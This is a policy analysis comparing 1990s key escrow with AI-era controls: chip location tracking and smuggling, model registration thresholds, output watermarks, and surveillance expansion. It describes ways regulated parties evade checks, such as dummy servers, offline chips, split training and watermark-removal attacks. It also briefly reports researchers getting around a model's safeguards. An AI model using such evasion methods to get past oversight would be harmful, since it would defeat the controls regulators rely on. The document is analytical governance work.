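An official in the vice president's office spoke of "a critical mass of companies" willing to cooperate. But joining the Key Recovery Alliance required little of a company. Bidzos remembered that some members wanted to help, while others just did not want to refuse a government proposal. Membership numbers are therefore poor evidence of how many companies would have sold key recovery, and no evidence that customers would have bought it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes the administration as promoting key recovery until 1998, so companies had little time to turn their promises into products.

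Key recovery also needed support from other governments. In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich countries, France supported the American proposal. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds. Britain supported it at first, but the Labour government elected in 1997 had doubts.

The OECD's guidelines, published that spring, allowed members to provide for lawful access to keys but did not endorse escrow. Rotenberg calls this an explicit rejection, which is a little too strong. The European Commission rejected escrow much more clearly in October.

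These decisions are better evidence for the companies' argument than the sales figures. A government can keep a product out of its market even if customers would have bought it, and without an international agreement, each country could have demanded its own keys or banned everyone else's.

### Trusted computing

A security chip for personal computers followed a different course. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) came from an industry group that included Intel, IBM, HP and Microsoft. Like the attestation functions in AI chips, it lets a computer prove something to an outsider:

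1. As the computer starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM.
2. The TPM adds the hash to a running record. Software can add to the record but cannot erase anything from it until the computer restarts.
3. The TPM signs the record in reply to an outsider's challenge, as an AI chip would, and the outsider compares it with the records that approved software would produce.

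The second step uses a simple formula:

new record = hash(old record, new measurement)

Changing any program changes every record after it, so an owner who runs modified software cannot produce the approved record without defeating the chip.

Around 2003, critics attacked this as a loss of control over one's own computer. The programmer Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, who had also worked on the 1997 report against key escrow, warned that companies could use it to lock customers into their software and to delete documents remotely. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed an "owner override", which would let owners choose to send a false report. With the override, a company could still have used attestation to find out whether an intruder had altered its own machines. But an override would be useless for catching smugglers, because outsiders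 could no longer use attestation against the owner.

The TPM became standard anyway, mostly for reasons that had little to do with reporting to outsiders. It was cheap, and manufacturers put it in business laptops to protect passwords and keys. In 2007, Microsoft released a version of Windows that could use it to encrypt the whole disk, and the US Defense Department told its buyers to get computers with a TPM where possible. Microsoft required TPMs in most new Windows PCs from 2016, and Windows 11 made the chip a standard requirement in 2021. Few customers chose to buy a TPM, since it came with the computer they bought.

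Remote attestation spread much less. Some employers use it to check laptops before letting them onto a network, and cloud companies use it to check servers. Recent *Call of Duty* games use it against cheating. Many banking apps rely on a similar check of the customer's phone. In 2023 Google proposed letting websites check visitors' devices this way, but it dropped the plan within months after other browser makers and privacy advocates objected. Far more people have therefore bought PCs with TPMs than have accepted the use that critics feared most.

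The TPM also met resistance in China, which restricted foreign encryption products and promoted its own equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module. The industry group later added support for Chinese ciphers to its standard, the kind of compromise Baker wished someone had tried with escrow. Compromise was easier with the TPM because it did not give any government a spare key.

Location checks could spread in the same way if they came free with something customers wanted, such as the monitoring in Fleet Intelligence. But PC owners could usually leave the TPM switched off, at least for the first decade, while a mandated location check must report even if the owner objects. A company that spends $100 million on GPUs can also afford lawyers to read the conditions, and is more likely than a laptop buyer to notice a function it dislikes.

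### China's purchases of Nvidia chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was worried that outsiders could track the chips and turn them off. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, apparently meaning the Chip Security Act. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "mature", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

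H20 sales were tiny in the following months. VectorShift, which summarises companies' earnings calls, puts them at about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was $57 billion, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), so the H20 contributed less than 0.1%. Nvidia had expected sizeable orders and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition when they didn't come. "Geopolitics" could include fear of tracking, American export rules and Beijing's wish to support Chinese chip makers.

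Later events make tracking look like a minor reason. In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to export the more powerful H200 to China case by case. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing discouraged purchases. In July Beijing was considering allowing about 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*).

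Analysts cited in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first H200s under individual import licences by August.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That was 48 times its H20 sales there a year earlier. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China but gave no reason.

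Between the two quarters, Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence and a House committee had approved the Chip Security Act. Chinese purchases still rose when Beijing wanted more training capacity, though they should have fallen further if fear of tracking had controlled them. The comparison is imperfect because the H200 is a much better chip than the H20 and Fleet Intelligence was optional at the time. In Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who studied chip tracking, gives the simpler explanation that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry.

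A legal requirement to track every exported chip could still change Beijing's mind, and would at least give the regulator a better argument for refusing the chips. But Congress may make Chinese opinion less relevant. Faisal reports that one of the measures lawmakers agreed in December to add to the defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If that ban became law, the customers that tracking could drive away would mostly be in other countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore.

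### Forecasts of lost chip sales

Those customers already have reasons to complain. In early November 2026, Udinmwen reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. One reaction was that this would "definitely hurt business". On 16 November, new American rules barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion the following year, according to Technopolis News.

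That forecast concerns a ban on certain customers. A cloud company in Malaysia that lost its Chinese clients would need fewer GPUs even if nobody tracked the chips, so critics of the Chip Security Act can't fairly blame location checks for this loss. But the checks may make the ban easier to enforce, and a company that profits from Chinese clients has an obvious reason to dislike them.

Nvidia's total revenue is also weak evidence of how buyers react. Nvidia reported $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and forecast $108 billion for the next quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre chips to China. On an earlier earnings call, it said cloud companies' capacity was sold out. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell a chip that one buyer rejects to another, so revenue can keep growing while some buyers leave. The loss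 might appear only when supply catches up.

Manufacturers' acceptance is better documented than buyers'. Nvidia now requires Fleet Intelligence for cloud companies outside the United States and, as Stanciuc reports, supports efforts in Congress to put the new remote-access rules into law. It announced these positions the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its best chips had reached China. Political pressure probably explains the timing. The company may still expect to lose customers, but it considers refusal more expensive.

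### The order on Anthropic's models

The American order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, affected customers much more suddenly. It even covered the company's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept other models available, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The law firm advised businesses to find every program that used the two withdrawn models and prepare to reroute it.

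Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which prompted the export control order, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The order had lasted 18 days.

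Competitors responded quickly. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promised "borderless" access, and that Japan's Sakana advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". They argue that the order damaged trust and that the damage will be hard to repair. Z.ai cannot have built its model in a day, so the order could have influenced its marketing and perhaps the release date, but not the decision to build the model.

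Graylin and Rosenwasser's best figure on actual use comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. The rise began well over a year before the order, so most of it must have other causes, such as price. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service designed for switching, so they are probably less loyal than most. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures for how many customers left Anthropic because of the order.

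The order banned access and did not require anyone to prove a fact, so it was not a verification mandate. It affected Americans partly because Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time. A system that could do so would have kept the models available to Americans, but every user would have had to prove their nationality. Verification can prevent a broader ban, as supporters of chip tracking say, but it can also make a narrower ban easier to impose.

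### What buyers could choose instead

Foreign customers in the 1990s could buy a commercial encryption product from another country. Denning, Schneier and Kapor all remember free software as too difficult for ordinary people, so it was less of an alternative than PGP's fame suggests. The table compares customers' options then and now.

| Product | Alternative for an unwilling buyer | How hard it is to switch |
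|---|---|---|
| Escrowed encryption in the 1990s | Foreign commercial encryption | Fairly easy for a business |
| Tracked AI chips | Chinese chips, or renting computing power | Hard, because supplies are short and software needs adapting |
| Models under registration or licensing | Models from another country | Often easy, if the other model is good enough |
| AI services that mark their output | A service without marks, or an open-weight model | Easy for many everyday uses |

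The argument about foreign sales is weaker for chips than it was for encryption. The other large American designers would have to follow the same law as Nvidia, and Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to meet even China's demand. This gives the United States more power over buyers, but also gives them a reason to invest in alternatives. Beijing's willingness to leave 600,000 good chips in Hong Kong suggests that some governments will accept a serious shortage to become independent of American suppliers.

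Models are closer to 1990s encryption, because a business can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code. Ordinary registration gives it little reason to switch, since the developer does the paperwork and customers may never notice. Companies in China have made hundreds of filings, but this isn't evidence of enthusiasm, because they had to file to reach the public. Licensing is riskier for customers because an authority can withdraw approval from a product they depend on, as the June order showed.

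Output tracing could meet more resistance from users, especially if the marks work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival did not. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but the result worried OpenAI enough that it was a consideration in holding back its watermarking tool. A law that covered every company would remove most of the rival's advantage, but it would not help much if users moved to open-weight models without watermarks.

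### The sales data that would help

Companies and governments could test the foreign-sales argument with records they already have. For chips, the useful comparison is between buyers who must accept tracking and similar buyers who need not:

effect of tracking = change in orders from tracked buyers − change in orders from untracked buyers

Nvidia's new rule covers neoclouds outside the United States but not those inside, so researchers could compare the two groups' orders before and after it began. If orders from the foreign companies fell by 12% over the next year and orders from the American ones fell by 4%, tracking might explain the difference of eight percentage points. But the ban on serving Chinese customers began two weeks earlier and affected the same foreign companies, so researchers would have to leave out any that had depended on Chinese clients.

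Orders and cancellations would reveal lost customers sooner than shipments, because a long order backlog can keep shipments steady for a year or more after customers leave. Researchers would also need to know what those customers bought instead. A switch to Huawei would support the critics, while a cancelled data centre might have nothing to do with tracking. If the Chip Security Act passed in its present form and let exporters choose between audits and location software, buyers' choices would also show which of the two they disliked less.

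For models, Anthropic's records from the summer of 2026 could provide an unusually good test. American and foreign customers lost Fable 5 at the same time and for the same reason, but the order targeted only the foreign customers. If 95% of American spending on the model returned within three months and only 88% of foreign spending did, the seven-point difference would be a reasonable first estimate of the lost trust. Anthropic would need to exclude customers who had already planned to leave and compare countries where the same rival models were available.

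## Can the regulated parties get round it?

Customers who dislike a mandated mechanism can openly buy something else. Smugglers, criminals and secretive developers have a stronger reason to avoid it, and some will break the law to do so. In the 1990s, experts could easily avoid American encryption controls, but most people lacked the skill.

### Encryption that crossed the border

Philip Zimmermann released PGP in 1991. Jarvis and Martin write that the threat of legislation sped up his work on it. One bill included language from Joe Biden, then a senator, that the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. Zimmermann claimed he shared the code only with other Americans, but it soon reached users worldwide. US Customs began investigating the export two months before the Clipper announcement. Federal prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 and gave no reason.

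The rules also did not cover printed source code, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of it from books exported legally from the United States and released an international version of PGP.

None of this worried the White House much. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired its encryption committee, remembered PGP as "background noise" and thought commercial products were a far greater threat to intelligence gathering. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, said the agency knew that criminals and terrorists could write their own encryption. Baker thought the agency would have accepted that if no company making more than $10 million a year had ever tried to write an encryption program, because small developers would make mistakes that the agency could exploit.

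The export controls worked for several years in the sense that they kept strong encryption out of the products ordinary people used, though motivated users got it anyway. The same pattern was a much bigger problem for key escrow, because criminals were among the most motivated users.

They would have had many products to choose from. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) counted 865 products from 55 countries, of which 304 were American, 546 were foreign and 15 were of undetermined origin. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. A 1999 survey had found 805 foreign products, but neither survey claimed to be complete, so the lower 2016 figure doesn't show that choice had shrunk.

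Of the foreign products, 95 came from Britain and France, whose governments seemed interested in requiring backdoors. If both countries had joined an American mandate, the other 451 would still have been outside it. Some developers could also move. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, had moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014.

Schneier and colleagues concluded that any mandatory backdoor would be ineffective, since smart criminals would switch products and careless ones would make other mistakes that got them caught. Their count of encryption products supports the claim about smart criminals better than the one about careless ones. It shows which products were available but not how many people used them, and the researchers judged foreign products to be as good as American ones partly by reading marketing materials. Many suspects seem to use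 whatever their phone offers. In 2025, American police reported encryption in fewer than a third of authorised wiretaps. A backdoor in the most popular products would therefore catch some criminals, but it would also weaken security for everyone else who used those products.

### How many chips reach China

The estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. The chips had about as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 378,000 chips, with as much computing power as 452,000 H100s, a figure easily mistaken for the number of chips.

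Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, approached the total from two directions:

- **Diversion:** It added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, reduced the total for allegations that might be false, and then increased it for smuggling that nobody had detected.
- **Resale:** It multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sold, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed the vendors.

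The two methods gave fairly similar medians, equivalent to 530,000 and 700,000 H100s. Some of the same chips and news reports appear in both, so the methods are not fully independent.

The known cases cover about 157,000 chips, and two companies account for 130,000 of them. Everything else depends on how much smuggling stays hidden:

chips smuggled = chips in known cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

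Known cases involve 150,000 smuggled chips, which implies a total of about 190,000 if the detection rate is 80%, 600,000 if it is 25%, and 1.5 million if it is 10%. Epoch used a median rate of 25%, influenced by estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a sensible guess, but chip smugglers may be better or worse at hiding than tax evaders. The Center for a New American Security's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) also gave a wide range for 2024 alone, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

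Nvidia has not narrowed the range. Jensen Huang, who admitted to senators on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was happening, would not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company at the centre of the hearing, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

### What the prosecutions reveal

The largest criminal case began in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer, which Epoch identifies as Supermicro. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce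 Department inspection, security cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the dummies.

If the allegations are true, this case is the best practical argument for attestation, because a dummy server can carry a real server's label but cannot sign a challenge. The case also exposes a weakness in the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, which would accept periodic on-site audits. Inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels might have approved this warehouse. They would need to turn on a random sample of the machines and verify each chip's identity by having it sign a challenge.

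Other cases followed in 2026:

- In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).
- In October, the FBI's investigation led to the arrest of a California business owner accused of using false paperwork and third countries to send China more than $300 million of servers, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

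American prosecutors have also charged three people over an alleged plan to ship chips through Thailand and four in a separate conspiracy case in Florida. These are accusations, and they provide little evidence about the methods of people who have not been caught.

A location check would not reveal who is using a GPU, as the Megaspeed case shows. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company, and the Chinese company Alibaba promised to be its main customer. Nvidia later counted about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, although the company had imported at least 136,000. Location checks might have helped find the missing 50,000, but the other 86,000 would have passed even if Alibaba was using all of them.

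The export rules of November 2026 deal with part of this problem. They restrict remote use by Chinese customers and require a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, as McGuire notes. Enforcing the remote-use restriction requires information about customers, which a chip's location does not provide.

### Chips that are offline or reported lost

A smuggler who cannot fake a chip's location can disconnect the chip from the internet. Large training runs need fast links between chips but not a connection to the public internet, so a cluster in China could run for years without responding to a landmark server.

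A chip's failure to respond to checks is weak evidence of smuggling by itself. Suppose a million chips are subject to checks, and repairs, storage or network faults keep 2% of the honestly owned ones, about 20,000, from responding in a given month. If smugglers hold another 5,000 unresponsive chips, only one in five unresponsive chips is smuggled. Investigators would do better to look at the share of each owner's chips that don't respond. A company with 2,000 chips should have about 40 unresponsive in a month, so if all 2,000 stop responding together, investigators should visit.

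An owner could also falsely report chips stolen or destroyed, which would be an easy way to evade the system without rules for checking such reports. Investigators could compare the place and date of the last valid reply with shipping records, put the missing chips on a watch list in case one replied again, and compare how often different owners reported losses. A regulator could also ask for the remains of destroyed chips.

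Checks would do even less about chips already in China. A manufacturer can add the function to older chips through a firmware update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. The hundreds of thousands of chips in Epoch's estimate would stay outside the system until they wore out or became obsolete.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented" because of gaps in enforcement, a growing grey market, and developers who learn to do more with fewer chips. That is probably right, but a check may still be worthwhile even if some people evade it. Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise describes the more modest aim of finding and disrupting large smuggling rings.

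### Staying under the registration threshold

A developer can often avoid registration without hiding anything. The thresholds are 10^25 training operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. A common approximation estimates the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of text it learns from:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. According to its technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens:

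6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a third of the computation set as the European threshold and about a thirtieth of that set by the American ones. In January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had reasons to use less computation that were unrelated to Western registration, such as a limited supply of chips. But its results show that a model could come close to the leading models of its time while staying well below the thresholds.

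As training methods improve, developers can achieve more capabilities while staying below a fixed computation threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that needs 4 × 10^26 operations today would need only 10^26 in 16 months. Progress may be slower for small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the historical gain appeared only at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than researchers had assumed.

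Ansari estimates that the computation leading developers use doubles about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of large models. One proposal he cites would raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would spare some weaker models the paperwork, but it would also let developers use more computation on a capable model before the paperwork applied. The European Commission can partly compensate by designating a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

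**Modifying an open-weight model** is another route. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for turning V3 into R1, compared with 2.8 million for training V3. An outsider who made an equally large improvement would have used only about 5% of the original computation. California law closes this gap by counting the original training together with later fine-tuning, but officials might never learn that someone had modified a downloaded model on a private computer.

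**Training at several sites** doesn't reduce the number of operations that the law counts, but it makes them harder for others to notice. A customer could divide 3 × 10^25 operations equally among six cloud companies, and each would see only half the European threshold. Ansari notes that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the work is spread across providers. But distance also makes training harder for the developer. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the same formula, that took 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the European threshold.

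**Training abroad** works best for a developer that does not need Western customers. EU law applies to any model offered on the European market, wherever the company trained it, but a company with no offices or sales in Europe is hard to fine. Satellites can sometimes detect the heat of an undeclared data centre. Ansari found no published study of how often estimates based on power use would misclassify other heavy computing as AI training.

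Regulators rely on developers' own counts, but this matters less while the leading companies are large, well known and eager to sell their models. A company with thousands of employees would also struggle to keep a huge training run secret.

Open-weight models limit what registration can achieve even if every leading company complies. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the state of the art by about three months on average. A safety report on a leading model may therefore describe capabilities that anyone will be able to download within a year. Officials could still use the report as an early warning, but they would have to act quickly.

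### How well watermarks survive

Watermarks generally survive ordinary handling, such as cropping, much better than deliberate attacks. In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria tested an image watermark called Stable Signature. They could still identify more than 90% of images after cropping away nine-tenths of each picture, with a false-positive rate below one in a million.

A watermark may not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked seven image watermarks without access to their detectors. Afterwards, the most resistant one was detectable in only 43% of images. In a removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. Experts achieved both results, but they can put their methods into software that anyone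 can use.

Text depends more on length. The Maryland researchers who developed the favoured-word method later asked people to paraphrase watermarked passages. They could still detect the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Suppose that rewriting lowers the share of favoured words from 70% to 55%. The remaining signal would be:

| Length of text | Favoured words expected by chance | Favoured words after rewriting | Distance from chance |
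|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 100 | 110 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 800 words | 400 | 440 | 2.8 standard deviations |
| 2,000 words | 1,000 | 1,100 | 4.5 standard deviations |

A detector could confidently identify the longest text but not the shortest. With a lower threshold, it would catch more rewritten texts but also wrongly flag more innocent writers. A school system that checked ten million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 100,000 at a rate of one in 100.

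Many generators have added no mark at all. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. That was before the European and Californian duties took effect, so the share should be higher now, except where people run open-weight models themselves.

Websites can also lose or ignore a mark that the generator added properly. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them, even though no one was trying to evade labelling. California will require large platforms to show provenance data, which addresses this failure more directly than a stronger watermark would.

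### Why a leaky check can still work

Suppose a smuggling ring sends ten shipments to China, and each has a 20% chance of triggering a location alert. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one alert is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

If there is also a 50% chance that the ring can fool the check every time, the probability of an alert falls to about 45%.

An alert arrives after the chips have moved, so it may not lead to their recovery. Its main value is in preventing later shipments. If each shipment has a 20% chance of triggering an alert, a ring will have delivered an average of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 shipments by its first alert. With a 5% chance, it would have delivered 20. If five more shipments get through before investigators respond, the totals rise to 10 and 25, so slow enforcement can lose much of the benefit. Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from other companies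 after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025.

Key escrow could not have relied on the same arithmetic, because a wiretap order names a particular suspect. The suspect could also avoid the risk completely by buying another telephone, whereas a smuggler has to move the tracked chips to make money.

How much evasion it takes to defeat a mandate depends on whether the authority needs to catch a particular case, most cases, or any one of many.

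| Goal | What has to work | Effect of partial evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Hear a named suspect's calls | The suspect uses an escrowed telephone | Fatal if suspects switch |
| Slow the general spread of encryption | Most people keep the weaker products | Tolerable for a time |
| Expose a smuggling ring | One of its shipments triggers an alert | Tolerable |
| Keep a military laboratory from getting a few hundred chips | Almost every shipment fails | Fatal |
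| Learn how leading developers manage risk | Most of them file honestly | Tolerable |
| Get warning of one exceptionally dangerous model | That model's developer files | Fatal |
| Label most synthetic pictures | The popular generators and platforms comply | Tolerable |
| Treat an unmarked picture as real | Every generator complies | Fatal |

The last goal is particularly dangerous because labelling can make people more trusting. Viewers who get used to labels on synthetic pictures may take a missing label as proof that a picture is genuine, which would make a forger's unlabelled picture more convincing than it was before the law.

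## Would it grow into wider surveillance?

So few people used Clipper that we can't tell whether officials would have found new uses for the escrowed keys. Wiretap equipment, printer marks and message scanning reached many millions of people, so we can compare their original purposes with their later uses.

### The wiretap law of 1994

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) became law on 25 October 1994. It required telephone carriers to build networks that police could tap, but the right to listen still depended on older wiretap laws. Congress exempted "information services", and a House committee's report on the bill listed email and internet service providers among the exempt companies.

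However, one clause allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to treat other companies as carriers. Their service had to replace "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", and covering them had to be in the public interest. The FCC did not use this clause for ten years. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) and the rulings that followed show how it then extended the law:

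1. On 10 March 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband and internet calls.
2. The FCC declined to do so immediately and asked for public comments.
3. On 5 August 2005, it adopted a rule covering broadband companies that run their own networks and internet calling services that connect to ordinary telephones.
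4. On 9 June 2006, a federal appeals court upheld the rule by two votes to one.
5. The companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply, a deadline the FCC confirmed in a second order.

The FCC read "substantial portion" broadly. Some companies argued that a service had to be in widespread use before the clause applied, but the FCC decided that the service only had to replace a significant function of one subscriber's telephone line. In 1994 people dialled up to the internet over their telephone lines, so broadband counted as a replacement. The exclusion for information services then protected only part of what an internet company did. The law covered transmitting an email but not storing it. The House report had drawn the same distinction, so its promise to internet providers was weaker than it looked.

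In the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the majority asked only whether the FCC had made a "reasonable policy choice". According to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, Senator Patrick Leahy, the main sponsor of the 1994 wiretap law, objected that the ruling went against Congress's intent by applying a law designed for the telephones of that time to the modern internet. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general rule that courts should defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. An agency would now find such an extension harder to defend. It might still be possible, because Congress had expressly given the FCC this decision.

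The extension cost the government little. In 1994 Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt older equipment, but RCR Wireless' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC* reports that the FCC refused to let carriers recover the cost of reconfiguring their networks.

Two limits on CALEA held. Private networks, such as those inside universities, stayed outside the law except where they connected to the public internet. The law also states that a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key. From 2010 the FBI sought a broader law that would reach encrypted messaging services, but it never got one. The FCC could reinterpret the word "carrier", but it had much less room to reinterpret the explicit rule on encryption.

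### Yellow dots on printed pages

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page. Xerox developed such marks in the 1980s to reassure governments that feared people would forge banknotes on colour copiers. Manufacturers rarely told buyers about them. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the pattern from one series of Xerox printers. It was a grid of 15 by 8 positions that encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The manufacturer or a shop may know who bought the printer, even though the grid doesn't contain a name.

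No known American statute requires the dots. The Foundation later wrote that government documents suggested the major manufacturers had secretly agreed with governments to keep printed pages traceable.

The best-known example of a possible new use dates from 2017, when The Intercept published a scan of a classified report leaked by Reality Winner, a government contractor. Outside experts decoded the dots and found the printer's serial number and the minute of printing. According to the FBI's affidavit, investigators identified Winner by finding that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. This differs from the common account that the dots caught her.

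The dots could therefore have helped investigators find a leaker, a purpose unrelated to forged banknotes, but there is no public evidence that they needed the dots. Because the printer marks every page, whether a forged banknote or a leaked memo, using the dots for a new purpose requires no technical change.

### India's search for the first sender

India's IT Rules of 2021 require messaging services with more than five million Indian users to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) lists the limits: a court or an authorised official must order the search, the offence must be serious, less intrusive methods must be inadequate, and the service does not have to disclose the message's content. If the first sender is abroad, the rule treats the first person to send the message within India as the originator.

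An encrypted service can't read old messages, so it has to record something in advance. One method that Indian officials suggested uses a hash:

1. The sender's app computes a hash of each message, and the service stores it with the account and the time.
2. Forwarding the message unchanged produces the same hash.
3. Police bring the service a copy of the message.
4. The service computes its hash and looks for the earliest match.

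Nobody knows in advance which message police will ask about, so the service must keep a hash of every message from everyone, even though the order itself is targeted. Anyone with access to the records could also test whether a particular sentence had ever been sent, and by whom, which partly undoes the promise to protect content. The search is easy to defeat, since changing one character changes the hash. Police can also accuse the wrong person, because someone who copies a rumour from a website and sends it first will look like its author.

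WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, and in April 2024 its lawyer said the service would leave India if it had to break its encryption. The rule was still in place in November 2026. Its list of offences includes threats to public order, a category a government could apply to a protest as well as a riot.

### Scanning private messages

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compare a hash of each photograph with a list from child protection organisations, and Apple's staff would look at an account only after about 30 matches.

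Critics objected that the same program could search for anything. It compares numbers, so replacing the list would turn a search for abuse images into a search for political cartoons. Apple promised to refuse such requests and to include only images that organisations in at least two countries had listed. It paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) lists that outcome among earlier developments. Because the scanner never launched, nobody can know whether Apple would have kept its promise. Apple later agreed with the critics and warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands for others.

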